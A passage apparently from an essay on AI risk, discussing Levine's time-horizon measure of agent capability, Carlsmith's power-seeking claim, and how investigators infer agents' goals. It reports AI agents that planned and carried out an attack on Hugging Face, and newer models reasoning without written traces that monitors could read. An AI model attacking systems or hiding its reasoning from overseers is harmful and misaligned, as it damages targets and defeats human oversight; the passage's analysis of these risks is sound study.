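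The time-horizon measure avoids many of these problems because anyone with the tasks and the system can test it. According to Levine, the horizon on software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. This is good evidence for Carlsmith's claim that people will be able to build powerful agents. But the measure doesn't identify goals, which Levine illustrates with a drone that can deliver either a pizza or a bomb, so it is not evidence about whether those agents will seek power.

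In practice, investigators often read an agent's written reasoning instead of applying any of these definitions. After the attack on Hugging Face, they read transcripts in which the agents had reasoned in ordinary language about how to carry it out. Recognising a written plan to break into a website doesn't require a formal definition. But Levine reports that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. If that continues, investigators will have to infer goals from behaviour or internal activity, and the definition they choose can change what they find.
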